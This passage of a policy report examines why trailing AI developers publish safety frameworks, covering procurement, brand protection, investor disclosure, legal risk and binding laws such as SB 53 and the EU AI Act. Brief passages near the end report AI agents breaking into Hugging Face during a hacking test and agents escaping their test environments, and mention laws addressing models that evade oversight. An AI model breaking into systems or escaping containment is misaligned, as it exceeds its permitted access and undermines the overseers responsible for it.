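"High" is the level for systems where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could have a severe or catastrophic effect on an agency or on individuals. Those words refer to harm involving the government's information and operations, not to the severe risks in a safety framework. An independent assessor tests security controls from a federal catalogue, including who can log in, how the system encrypts data, what it records and how staff respond to an incident, but does not have to check whether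 the model could help a user make a pathogen.

Cohere inherited some of these controls by running its models on Game Warden, a platform that already had FedRAMP authorisation. Second Front says this took less than 90 days and removed the need for a government sponsor, whereas the traditional route can take years. The announcement does not explain what an assessor examined in Cohere's own software or mention the safety framework.

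Borrowing a secure platform is legitimate, and it probably protects agencies better than a hurried system built from scratch. But the approval is weaker evidence about Cohere than it first appears, because much of the inspected work was done by others. Cohere would find it harder to rely on a platform in this way for severe risk. A platform can provide encryption for every model that runs on it, but each model has its own dangerous abilities, so someone would have to test Cohere's models themselves.

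### What buyers weigh and what sellers disclose

Surveys suggest that business customers choose models mainly for performance, security and cost, although the best-known surveys come from investors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in several AI developers, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders that year and concluded that performance mattered more than price when companies changed models. Severe risk was not a major factor in either survey, but it may not have been among the answers offered. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what buyers usually discuss than of what they would say if asked about severe risk.

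Developers that sell to businesses might still disclose more about their models, since customers demand documents. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, offers a rough test. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was about 41 out of 100.

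IBM scored highest on the index with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. xAI and the image generator Midjourney, which are better known for consumer products, scored lowest with 14 each. But Amazon and Mistral also have many business customers, and they scored only 39 and 18. Business customers may encourage openness but do not guarantee it, and the sample is too small to conclude more. The index did not cover Cohere.

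The topics developers disclosed matter more here than the totals. Most developers revealed little about their training data, the computing power they used, or what happened after release. Only IBM gave enough information for outsiders to reproduce its training data. Businesses have a direct interest in training data because they could face copyright claims over what a model produces.

Yet IBM, the most open company in the index, is also the Seoul signatory that published a summary of its governance practices instead of a safety framework. Its customers may have encouraged it to disclose a lot, but apparently not to write the framework it had agreed to in Seoul.

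### Who would pay to protect strangers

For a bank, asking about data is a much better use of time than asking about biological weapons, so it would be a little unfair to blame customers for doing so. A bank that insisted on tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons would pay more or have fewer suppliers to choose from, mainly to protect strangers. The tests might not protect them very well either, because an attacker could use a different model.

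Liability could give customers a reason to ask about a model's dangerous abilities before buying, if the model could cause harm through their own products. If a bank's chatbot gave a member of the public instructions for an attack, the victims might sue the bank, and the bank would want the supplier to share the cost. But customer liability covers only some of the ways a model could cause severe harm. An attacker could also download a model or use a stolen copy, and a court would have no obvious reason to hold the bank responsible for that.

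One insurer may cover hundreds of companies that use the same model, so it has to worry about a single failure producing hundreds of claims. In 2026 American insurers began to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary liability policies. A customer without cover has more reason to question its supplier, though it may accept the risk instead.

Insurers can also make tests a condition of cover. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents developed by a start-up that works with insurers, includes requirements on cyber misuse and on catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. According to Virtualization Review, the Cloud Security Alliance now provides a mapping between its own controls and AIUC-1. Questions about severe risk could therefore become part of ordinary purchasing paperwork without each customer having to think of them. But the standard is voluntary,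 and most suppliers can still sell without it.

Regulated industries could move faster. Banks have to satisfy their regulators, and FS-ISAC already based its guide partly on American regulators' guidance about suppliers. If regulators asked banks what they knew about a model's dangerous abilities, banks would soon add the question to their own supplier forms. Suppliers would then have to answer it to keep their banking customers.

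Banks, hospitals and power companies have their own reason to ask about a developer's safety practices, because they are obvious targets for a major cyberattack. A single bank gains little protection by choosing a safer supplier, since attackers can use another developer's models. A large group of banks could do more by refusing to buy from any developer that had not tested its models' hacking ability and acted on the results. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, would be a natural place to agree on such a rule.

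Governments have the weakest excuse for overlooking risks to people outside the contract, because protecting those people is part of their job. They can also change their purchasing terms quickly. President Trump signed the order on ideological bias in July 2025, Vought issued instructions to agencies that December, and the Department of Energy had a clause with financial penalties by May 2026. Governments could have introduced a clause asking for the results of dangerous-capability tests in the same way. Agencies would need experts to read the results, and some results would have to stay confidential, but government security specialists already handle confidential information.

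### When the buyer objects to the limits

Some customers want a supplier to make fewer safety commitments. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The two sides could not agree, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), an article from the American law firm Burr & Forman, calls the split a "very public breakup".

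GSA's first draft clause, from March 2026, would have required contractors to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems for any lawful government purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). A supplier that wanted the right to refuse particular uses would have found the clause hard to sign.

Anthropic's two bans were about what the government itself might do with a model. Safety frameworks mainly deal with other dangers, and the Pentagon has its own reasons to want protection from those. The dispute is therefore not evidence that the government opposes tests for severe risk. But other suppliers can see from it that they could lose a very large customer by refusing to drop a limit.

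A developer behind the frontier with few government contracts has good reason to avoid such a dispute. When Cohere reached FedRAMP High two months after GSA's draft, Second Front promoted Cohere's models to agencies that wanted AI they could "fully govern and deploy on their own terms".

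## Brand protection at large companies

Samsung, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments, and each has a reputation worth far more than the AI models it trains. Customers who hear that an Amazon model helped someone attack a hospital might reconsider using Amazon's cloud, speakers and shop. Cohere has a less valuable brand to protect, and it can hardly avoid the risk because it sells little besides AI.

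Suppose a large company has annual sales of $500 billion, of which $1 billion comes from its own AI models. If a scandal over one model cut total sales by half a percent, the company would lose $2.5 billion in sales, more than the models bring in. The company therefore has a strong reason to publish a safety framework, which helps it prevent such a scandal and, if one happens anyway, show that it had taken the danger seriously.

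For the same reason, the company's lawyers are cautious about what the framework promises. A precise promise about a minor product could draw a lawsuit against the whole company, so the lawyers more readily accept a document that nobody could prove the company had broken.

In the earlier model, a big brand means a larger L, the loss from exposure. If L is 50 instead of 5, with the other numbers unchanged, doing the work pays once q, the chance of a check, passes 0.1 instead of 0.4. But the company can also lower q by wording its document vaguely, because a check cannot expose a broken promise if the company never made one. If vague wording cuts q from 0.15 to 0.05, the expected cost of an empty document falls from 9 to 3, so doing the work, at a cost of 6, no longer pays.

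### Samsung and IBM

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and deals with AI that runs on consumer devices. It describes how Samsung checks the quality and privacy of its data and keeps records of each model. Samsung runs public benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and its red team attacks models by hand and with automated tools in an isolated environment. After a final report, the developers consider whether to retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the evaluators plan a second assessment. A team that followed this process would probably catch many of the faults that embarrass a maker of phones and televisions.

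Samsung does not mention biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control in its framework. It sets no capability threshold, gives no condition for withholding a model and publishes no results. Some of these gaps are defensible because a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to pose a severe risk, but Samsung could have made that argument and supported it with test scores. Samsung also often promises only effort, saying it will "take steps to" evaluate data or meet safety standards. It says the whole approach is meant to protect "our users and us".

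Samsung has also described the promise behind its safety framework in a way that obscures the framework's gaps. Samsung's *AI Ethics*, a web page updated in June 2026, says the company joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge and fulfilled it by, among other things, announcing the framework. But the pledge never required a framework. In the copy kept by "The World and Japan" Database, the companies only "recognize" the Seoul commitments and say they will work in line with them. Samsung's framework therefore went beyond what the pledge required, but it fell short of the commitments. Samsung may simply have confused the two agreements, which were announced a day apart.

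On 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, IBM published *Trustworthy AI at scale*, which explains how the company's existing governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". IBM points to its ethics principles, its tracking of data and models, and a guide to the responsible use of Granite, its family of language models. The guide covers data preparation, training, evaluation and later improvements. IBM also lists its partnerships, research laboratories and free software tools, including models that detect risky questions and answers.

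Much of this is useful, and IBM's openness about Granite earned it the top transparency score that year. But IBM does not name the severe risks it watches for, set a threshold or say when it would hold a model back. It calls itself a trusted partner to banks, telecoms companies and health care providers, and seems to have written mainly for them. IBM later presented Granite's certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, as a reason for similar buyers to feel confident. It could reassure those customers with governance work it had already done, so a separate study of biological weapons would have added cost without winning many sales.

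Neither company appears to have suffered a penalty. The British government still lists both as signatories, and although METR lists them separately from the twelve companies with frameworks, few phone buyers read its website. Both avoided the more obvious embarrassment of having nothing to show in Paris.

### What Amazon and Microsoft say about their reasons

Amazon and Microsoft published much fuller documents. Amazon traces its framework to one of its leadership principles, "Success and Scale Bring Broad Responsibility", and to its endorsement of the Seoul commitments. In the security section, it mentions the trust of millions of customers, including governments, hospitals and banks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, reported that when Amazon joined, its policy chief, David Zapolsky, also spoke of experiences "our customers trust".

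Amazon also has a regulatory motive. In a review of its voluntary commitments, Amazon welcomed the summits in Britain and Seoul partly because they prepared the way for "international interoperability". A company that operates in dozens of countries would rather follow one set of rules than many, and voluntary promises give it some influence over those rules.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) says less about reputation. Microsoft cites its Seoul promise and calls the framework "targeted and proportional" because it examines the most capable models without burdening the rest. That concern is sensible, since Microsoft trains many small models for speed and low cost. But no company would announce that it wrote a safety framework to protect its sales, so stated reasons are weak evidence of motives.

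The scope of Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks is better evidence of whether they exist only to protect the brand. Both companies sell access to other developers' models, and a customer harmed by one of those models could well blame the company that sold it. If protecting the brand were the only aim, each framework should cover every powerful model on the company's cloud. Amazon's covers only frontier models "developed by Amazon", and Microsoft likewise applies its tests for severe risk to its own models.

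The two companies' frameworks leave out some of the most capable models they sell. One explanation is that the original developer is better placed to test its model and often has its own framework. Another is legal caution, since Amazon would be taking responsibility for a model it hadn't trained and might not be free to inspect. Amazon could close part of the gap by requiring each developer on its cloud to show recent test results, without vouching for those results itself.

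Amazon also narrowed the main Seoul promise, which covers both developing and deploying a dangerous model. Amazon promises only that it won't deploy one, so it could keep training such a model, and thieves or its own staff might still misuse it. If a test result exceeds a threshold, the report goes to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and a lawyer.

Microsoft says it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. But it gives a model the detailed assessment that would reveal such a risk only if the model shows frontier capabilities, which Microsoft defines as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond it in most of them. A company whose models trail the leaders can therefore make this promise with very little risk of having to pause. Microsoft's commitments to outside involvement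 are less firm, with experts taking part in evaluations "as appropriate" and third parties helping to test security "where appropriate".

### How much investors ask for

Large companies tell investors that AI could hurt their reputations. US law requires listed companies to describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) examined annual reports filed by companies in the S&P 500 share index up to August 2025 and found that 72% named AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. Harm to reputation was the most common AI risk, named by 38% of companies. By April 2026 the overall share for 2025 had risen to 83%, according to PR Newswire's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* (2026).

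The companies mostly worried about ordinary failures. Forty-five feared damage to their reputation from disappointing AI projects, 42 from mistakes by tools that customers used, and 24 from mishandled private data. These worries would lead a company to test its chatbot for rude or false answers long before testing whether it would help someone with a pathogen.

The figures also overstate how carefully companies have thought about AI. The law firm Jones Walker points out that lawyers draft these passages defensively and often compare them with other companies' wording. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in Britain. In 2025, 41.2% mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% contained a discussion he classed as substantive. Across all the years he studied, only seven reports disclosed any harm.

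American companies rarely admit to harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after each one. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as wrong answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Amazon had named the relevant type of risk beforehand in only 8 of 150 cases.

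Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company of Amazon's size. If so, this counts against the idea that a large brand makes a company careful, because a wealthy company has more to lose but can also absorb a loss more easily. In their study, the category that includes cyberattacks and weapons was among the better covered, probably because attacks can hurt the company too. But a general sentence about AI was often enough to count as a match, so the study can't show that anyone had assessed the danger.

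Shareholders can also press a company through proposals at its annual meeting, though the votes are usually advisory. At Microsoft, a proposal for a report on AI and misinformation won about 21% of the vote in December 2023, and one on where the company gets its training data won about 36% a year later. At Amazon, a proposal for a board committee on AI won about 10% in May 2024. A proposal that wins more than a third of the vote is hard for managers to ignore, but the most successful of these concerned data, which can lead to copyright and privacy claims. None of the three asked for tests of whether a model could help with a biological weapon.

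Constantinou (2026), in *Could awareness of responsible AI development be driving the stock market's gains?*, cites a 2025 survey by the accountancy firm PwC in which investors favoured companies that expand their use of AI while strengthening governance and risk controls. A company could satisfy these investors with a committee and a well-designed report, because few of them could judge a test for dangerous abilities. Few directors could help them, since PR Newswire reports that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors have disclosed AI expertise.

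Some evidence suggests that a reputation for good governance helps a company's share price. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang Renjie, 2026) compared share prices over the two weeks after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Companies with low scores for environmental, social and governance practices did 4 percentage points worse than those with high scores, after allowing for how much AI might raise their productivity. The effect was concentrated in social matters, particularly data privacy and security. Such scores often depend heavily on published policies, so a company may be able to improve its score by publishing a good policy as well as by behaving well.

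### The legal cost of a precise promise

Customers and shareholders may rely on what a company says in its safety framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

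In February 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, a start-up that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. A developer that falsely told customers it tested every model for dangerous abilities would risk similar action.

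Statements about corporate responsibility can count as advertising too. In *Kasky v. Nike*, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that state laws against false advertising could apply to Nike's public statements about working conditions at its suppliers' factories. Nike had made the statements in letters and press releases to answer its critics, and an AI company might publish a safety framework for the same reason. The court did not decide whether the statements were false, and Nike settled the following year. But the ruling gave large brands a reason to have lawyers review their ethical promises before publishing them.

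Shareholders and financial regulators can challenge misleading claims about AI under securities law. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Delphia, an investment adviser, had claimed to use clients' data in its AI when it had no such ability. Delphia paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) notes that the SEC has not written disclosure rules specifically for AI. Cases like this therefore rest on the general ban on misleading investors. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) predicts that the growing number of statements about AI will lead to more lawsuits.

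Vague statements are legally much safer than specific ones. A pension fund sued Hewlett-Packard after the company's chief executive, who had publicly promoted its code of ethics, resigned for breaking it. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled for the company, reasoning that a code of ethics expresses aspirations and is not a factual claim that the company always meets them. The court's jurisdiction includes Washington State, where Amazon and Microsoft are based.

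A lawyer who knows these cases will edit a draft with them in mind. If the safety team writes the first sentence in the table below, the lawyer might ask what happens when an outside tester is late or the results would help an attacker. Both questions are reasonable, and the easiest way to address them is usually to soften the verb.

| Draft | What would break the promise |
|---|---|
| "We will test every model for help with biological weapons before release and publish the results within 30 days." | One untested model, or results published on day 31 |
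| "We will test our most capable models for severe risks and share relevant findings." | Testing nothing, though the company could argue about which models and findings count |
| "We may, as appropriate, assess models for relevant risks." | Nothing |

The last sentence would protect the company in court but give readers almost no information. The lawyer could have addressed the same worries by adding exceptions. The company could promise to publish its results within 30 days unless they would help an attacker, in which case it would show them to a government safety institute. Outsiders could still catch the company breaking its promise, and the company would not have to publish anything dangerous.

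Companies can soften their wording only so far. Allmendinger and colleagues note that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. California law now also penalizes the developers it covers for breaching their frameworks. Most other companies are still safest saying little, because they can be sued for a false statement but usually face no consequences for staying silent.

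### Does an AI incident damage a large brand?

The case for brand protection assumes that customers or investors would punish a company for an AI failure. Researchers usually test this with an event study. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) explains that an analyst first estimates how a company's shares normally move with its industry and the wider market, then uses that pattern to predict the return on the day of the news. If the analyst predicts a fall of 1% and the shares fall by 3%, the abnormal return is −2%. When bad news about one AI company also lowers its rivals' share prices, the analyst predicts a larger fall, so the incident looks less costly than it was.

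*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applied the method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, and more recent failures reduced it more. Inaccurate answers caused the largest losses, followed by safety, privacy and fairness problems. Small firms lost a larger percentage of their value than large ones, which again suggests that size gives some protection. A large company could still lose more money, since 0.5% of $2 trillion is $10 billion.

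*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average short-term loss of about 21%. But this estimate covers only five American firms, so one or two that were already in trouble could account for most of the result. The loss across the rest of the industry was 0.13% over three days.

Companies may also benefit from disclosing a risk before an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others in which share prices reacted less to incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. This may be because investors are less surprised, or because careful companies both disclose more and respond better. If a short warning is enough to reduce the drop in share price, a company can get some of this protection without doing any safety work.

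Two well-known cases suggest that an AI failure can severely damage a large company, but that the damage doesn't always last or spread to its other businesses. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a factual mistake. Investors seem to have feared that Google was falling behind in AI. The shares had recovered by the summer. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles and lost its permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. General Motors still sold more cars in the United States in 2024 than in 2023, so the failure apparently did little harm to Chevrolet.

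OpenAI's revenue after July 2026 is weak evidence for the same conclusion. That month, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. Customers did not leave in large numbers. But the two figures may not measure the same thing, OpenAI released a much stronger model in between, and nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown without the attack. OpenAI also differs from Samsung and Amazon because people come to it for the AI itself and may tolerate more risk to get the best model.

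None of these incidents caused mass deaths, the kind of harm a safety framework is supposed to prevent. A company linked to a successful biological attack would probably suffer far more than Alphabet did over a wrong answer, and it might not recover. But managers have no past case from which to estimate that loss, and they see embarrassing chatbot answers every month, so a brand team with a limited budget will usually spend it on preventing those answers.

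## Regulatory goodwill and the arrival of binding rules

A company can estimate the penalty for breaking a law more reliably than it can predict how customers would react to an AI disaster. Before such a law exists, a safety framework may earn goodwill from the people who will write and enforce it. Lawmakers might delay the law, soften it, or model it on what the company already does, or officials might treat the company leniently once the law applies. Leniency is the easiest of these rewards to tie to real safety work, because enforcement officials can question an individual company, whereas lawmakers mostly judge the industry as a whole.

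### Doing just enough to keep a law away

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why companies might regulate themselves to prevent legislation. It compares the public to a business deciding whether to enter a market. People who want a law will organise and lobby for it only if the law would benefit them enough to justify the campaign. If companies voluntarily limit harm first, a law would add less, and a campaign may no longer be worthwhile.

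Suppose a law would give the public extra safety worth 12, and a campaign to pass it would cost 5. If companies do nothing, the public gains 7 by campaigning. If companies voluntarily provide safety worth 7, the law would add only 5, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so companies have no reason to provide more. If the campaign would cost 9, they can stop at 3, and if it would cost more than 12, they don't need to provide any. The theory therefore predicts stronger self-regulation where the public is better organised and so can campaign at lower cost.

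Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals. Firms reduced their releases when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by growth in conservation group membership. The measure is indirect, since those members might also boycott polluters or sue them. The result is compatible with King and Lenox's finding that members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other firms, because a firm can respond to public pressure whether or not it joins a programme.

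The theory fits follower developers less well. The public can look up a factory's reported emissions but cannot see whether a developer has tested its models, so an empty framework might hold off a law as effectively as a real one. Because a law would apply to the whole industry, Cohere would also share the benefit of any delay with every competitor, including those that published nothing, while paying the full cost of its own framework. And lawmakers worried about severe risks look mainly at the leading developers, whose behaviour Cohere cannot control.

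Voluntary safety frameworks did not prevent a binding law in California, where the governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, about seven months after the Paris deadline. The legislature cited these frameworks in its case for mandatory ones. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it acknowledged that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough.

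Amendments did soften the bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and kept risk assessments of models used inside a company out of public view. Ordinary lobbying could explain these changes even if safety frameworks had no effect. A Silicon Valley trade group opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

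Follower developers benefited too, because the legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But coverage depended on a company's revenue and computing power, so a small developer received the same relief whether or not it had published a safety framework.

### Shaping the rules and being treated gently

A company that already follows a practice has reason to welcome a law that requires it, since the law will cost its competitors more. Innes and Sam (2008) include this among the possible motives for cutting pollution voluntarily, along with discouraging campaigns for stricter rules, avoiding lawsuits and boycotts, and receiving fewer inspections. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with wanting to raise rivals' costs, but equally consistent with a sincere concern about severe risks.

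A developer behind the frontier is more likely to want rules that demand little of companies like itself, or that are the same everywhere. Amazon, for example, hopes for consistent international rules. A company's lobbyists can use its published framework as an example of the rules it would accept.

Even a vague framework could affect other companies' duties. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If most of the industry publishes vague documents, a developer could argue that the consensus is vague too. California's courts have not yet decided how much weight that argument would carry.

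Gentle treatment has a different weakness, because officials often show it by inspecting less. In the earlier model, the company whose work costs 6 does it when the audience checks half the time, but not when the audience checks one time in five. A regulator that rewarded published frameworks by cutting inspections that far would remove the reason to do the work. It could avoid this by inspecting less only after confirming that a company ran its tests.

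### What signing the EU Code brings

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Providers can show compliance by following the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts wrote for the European Commission, which published it that July. The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all these providers. Its Safety and Security chapter, which requires a safety framework, applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

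A developer can cross the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk without leading the field. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data. NVIDIA trained its 2024 model Nemotron-4 340B, which has 340 billion parameters, on 9 trillion fragments, so the estimate is about 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

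Companies that sign the code mainly gain an easier relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to the code, and signatories will benefit from increased trust. The Commission also promised to treat early gaps as good-faith delays. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information and access to its models.

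This is better designed than a general promise of leniency. Officials still supervise signatories, but they know in advance what to ask for. Signatories can withdraw at any time, though their legal duties remain.

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. NVIDIA, Naver, G42 and Meta were not on the list, even though all four were among the twelve companies that METR listed as having published safety frameworks. Samsung, which was not among those twelve, was also absent.

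Signing the code is weak evidence of a follower's safety work, because a company without a systemic-risk model can sign the whole code without having to produce a safety framework. Such a company can also volunteer to apply the safety chapter to models it names. That would be far more convincing than signing alone, since the company would be accepting supervision it could have avoided.

### Europe begins to ask questions

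The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with annual sales of $500 billion, the maximum fine would be $15 billion.

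The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes two sets. In one, the office asked companies, including developers of some of the world's most advanced models, about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies for detailed summaries of their training data and an account of how each complied with copyright law. These companies had neither published such summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

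Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that the requests, titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than the title suggests. A provider risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Unlike anyone who graded the Seoul commitments, the AI Office can therefore check more than what a company has written.

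So far, the Commission's known questions about safety have gone to frontier companies. In November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She added that it could open investigations.

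Checking the leading models first is sensible for an office with limited staff, since those models are more dangerous. A follower developer may therefore expect a letter about copyright sooner than one about biological weapons. The fine for neglecting severe risk is large, but the chance of a check may still be small. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement.

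### California makes a framework binding

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the European one, and the count includes operations used in later fine-tuning. Only a "large frontier developer", whose revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework.

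A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The document has to cover ten subjects:

- national and international standards and industry best practice;
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how the company assesses them;
- safeguards that respond to those assessments;
- reviews before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself;
- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
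- updates to the framework;
- protection of unreleased model weights;
- responses to serious incidents;
- internal governance;
- risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that evades oversight.

Several follower frameworks would need new material to meet this list. Those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds in METR's December 2025 comparison. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model, and say how far outsiders were involved. This requirement addresses the main weakness of the voluntary documents, which is that a company can publish one without running any tests.

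California also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must let these employees raise concerns anonymously and must send them monthly updates. These rules could make dangers and violations more likely to be exposed, at little cost to the state.

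The fines are modest. A large developer that breaks the law or fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A $6 million annual testing programme would cost more than several such fines. A public finding of broken safety promises would probably hurt Amazon or Microsoft more than the payment.

The revenue test also leaves a gap for smaller companies. One that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's penalty section names only large developers. The legislature recognised that models from smaller or trailing companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and left that risk to later legislation.

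The limit of 10^26 is fixed for now, unlike the Seoul definition of frontier AI, which rises as the leading companies advance. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they apply to models and developers at the frontier. If the legislature raised the limit to keep pace with the leading companies, a trailing company could again escape its duties while its models became more dangerous.

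### Which followers the laws reach

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar tests of computing power and revenue. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will also require outside audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026.

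South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its duties to assess and reduce the risks of very capable models apply to those trained with at least 10^26 operations, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Other parts of the Act govern "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields such as health care and lending. The impact assessments in Naver's revised framework cover similar services, so the company may have shifted its attention to the part of the law most likely to affect it.

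Developers seldom publish how much computation they used, so most of the entries in this table are estimates. They concern each company's own models.

| Company | Signed the EU Code | EU duties on systemic risk | Framework duty in California and New York | Korean duties for very capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Yes | Uncertain | No, while revenue stays below $500 million | Probably not |
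| Naver | Not listed | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not yet |
| G42 | Not listed | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Amazon | Yes | Probably | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Microsoft | Yes | Probably | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| NVIDIA | Not listed | Probably | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Microsoft shows why the American entries are less certain than the European ones. It said in August 2025 that it had trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. At 40% of their theoretical speed, that many chips perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks but take more than six months to reach 10^26. Microsoft probably passed the European limit with this model and may have passed the American one with a later model.

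The AI Act still applies to NVIDIA, even though the company has not signed the code. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and NVIDIA would then have to show in some other way that it manages the systemic risk of any model above the limit. Goodwill matters most for Cohere, Naver and G42, which may have no binding duty to publish a framework anywhere.

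### A voluntary framework and its legal version

Anthropic is a leading developer, but it is a useful example because it has both a voluntary framework and one required by law. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023, and it later wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. Anthropic says much of the compliance framework grew out of practices it had followed for years.

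The clearest addition is cyber offence, which the legal version places in the same tiered system as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The voluntary policy in force when SB 53 passed had formal thresholds for weapons and for AI research, but treated cyber operations as a subject for further investigation. The legal version also covers sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents, as the law requires.

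A follower with a thin framework would have to change much more. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a document based on the EU Code and SB 53 might contain, and marks which passages come from each. METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with either, and does not consider it state of the art. Even so, the draft includes much that Cohere's framework lacks.

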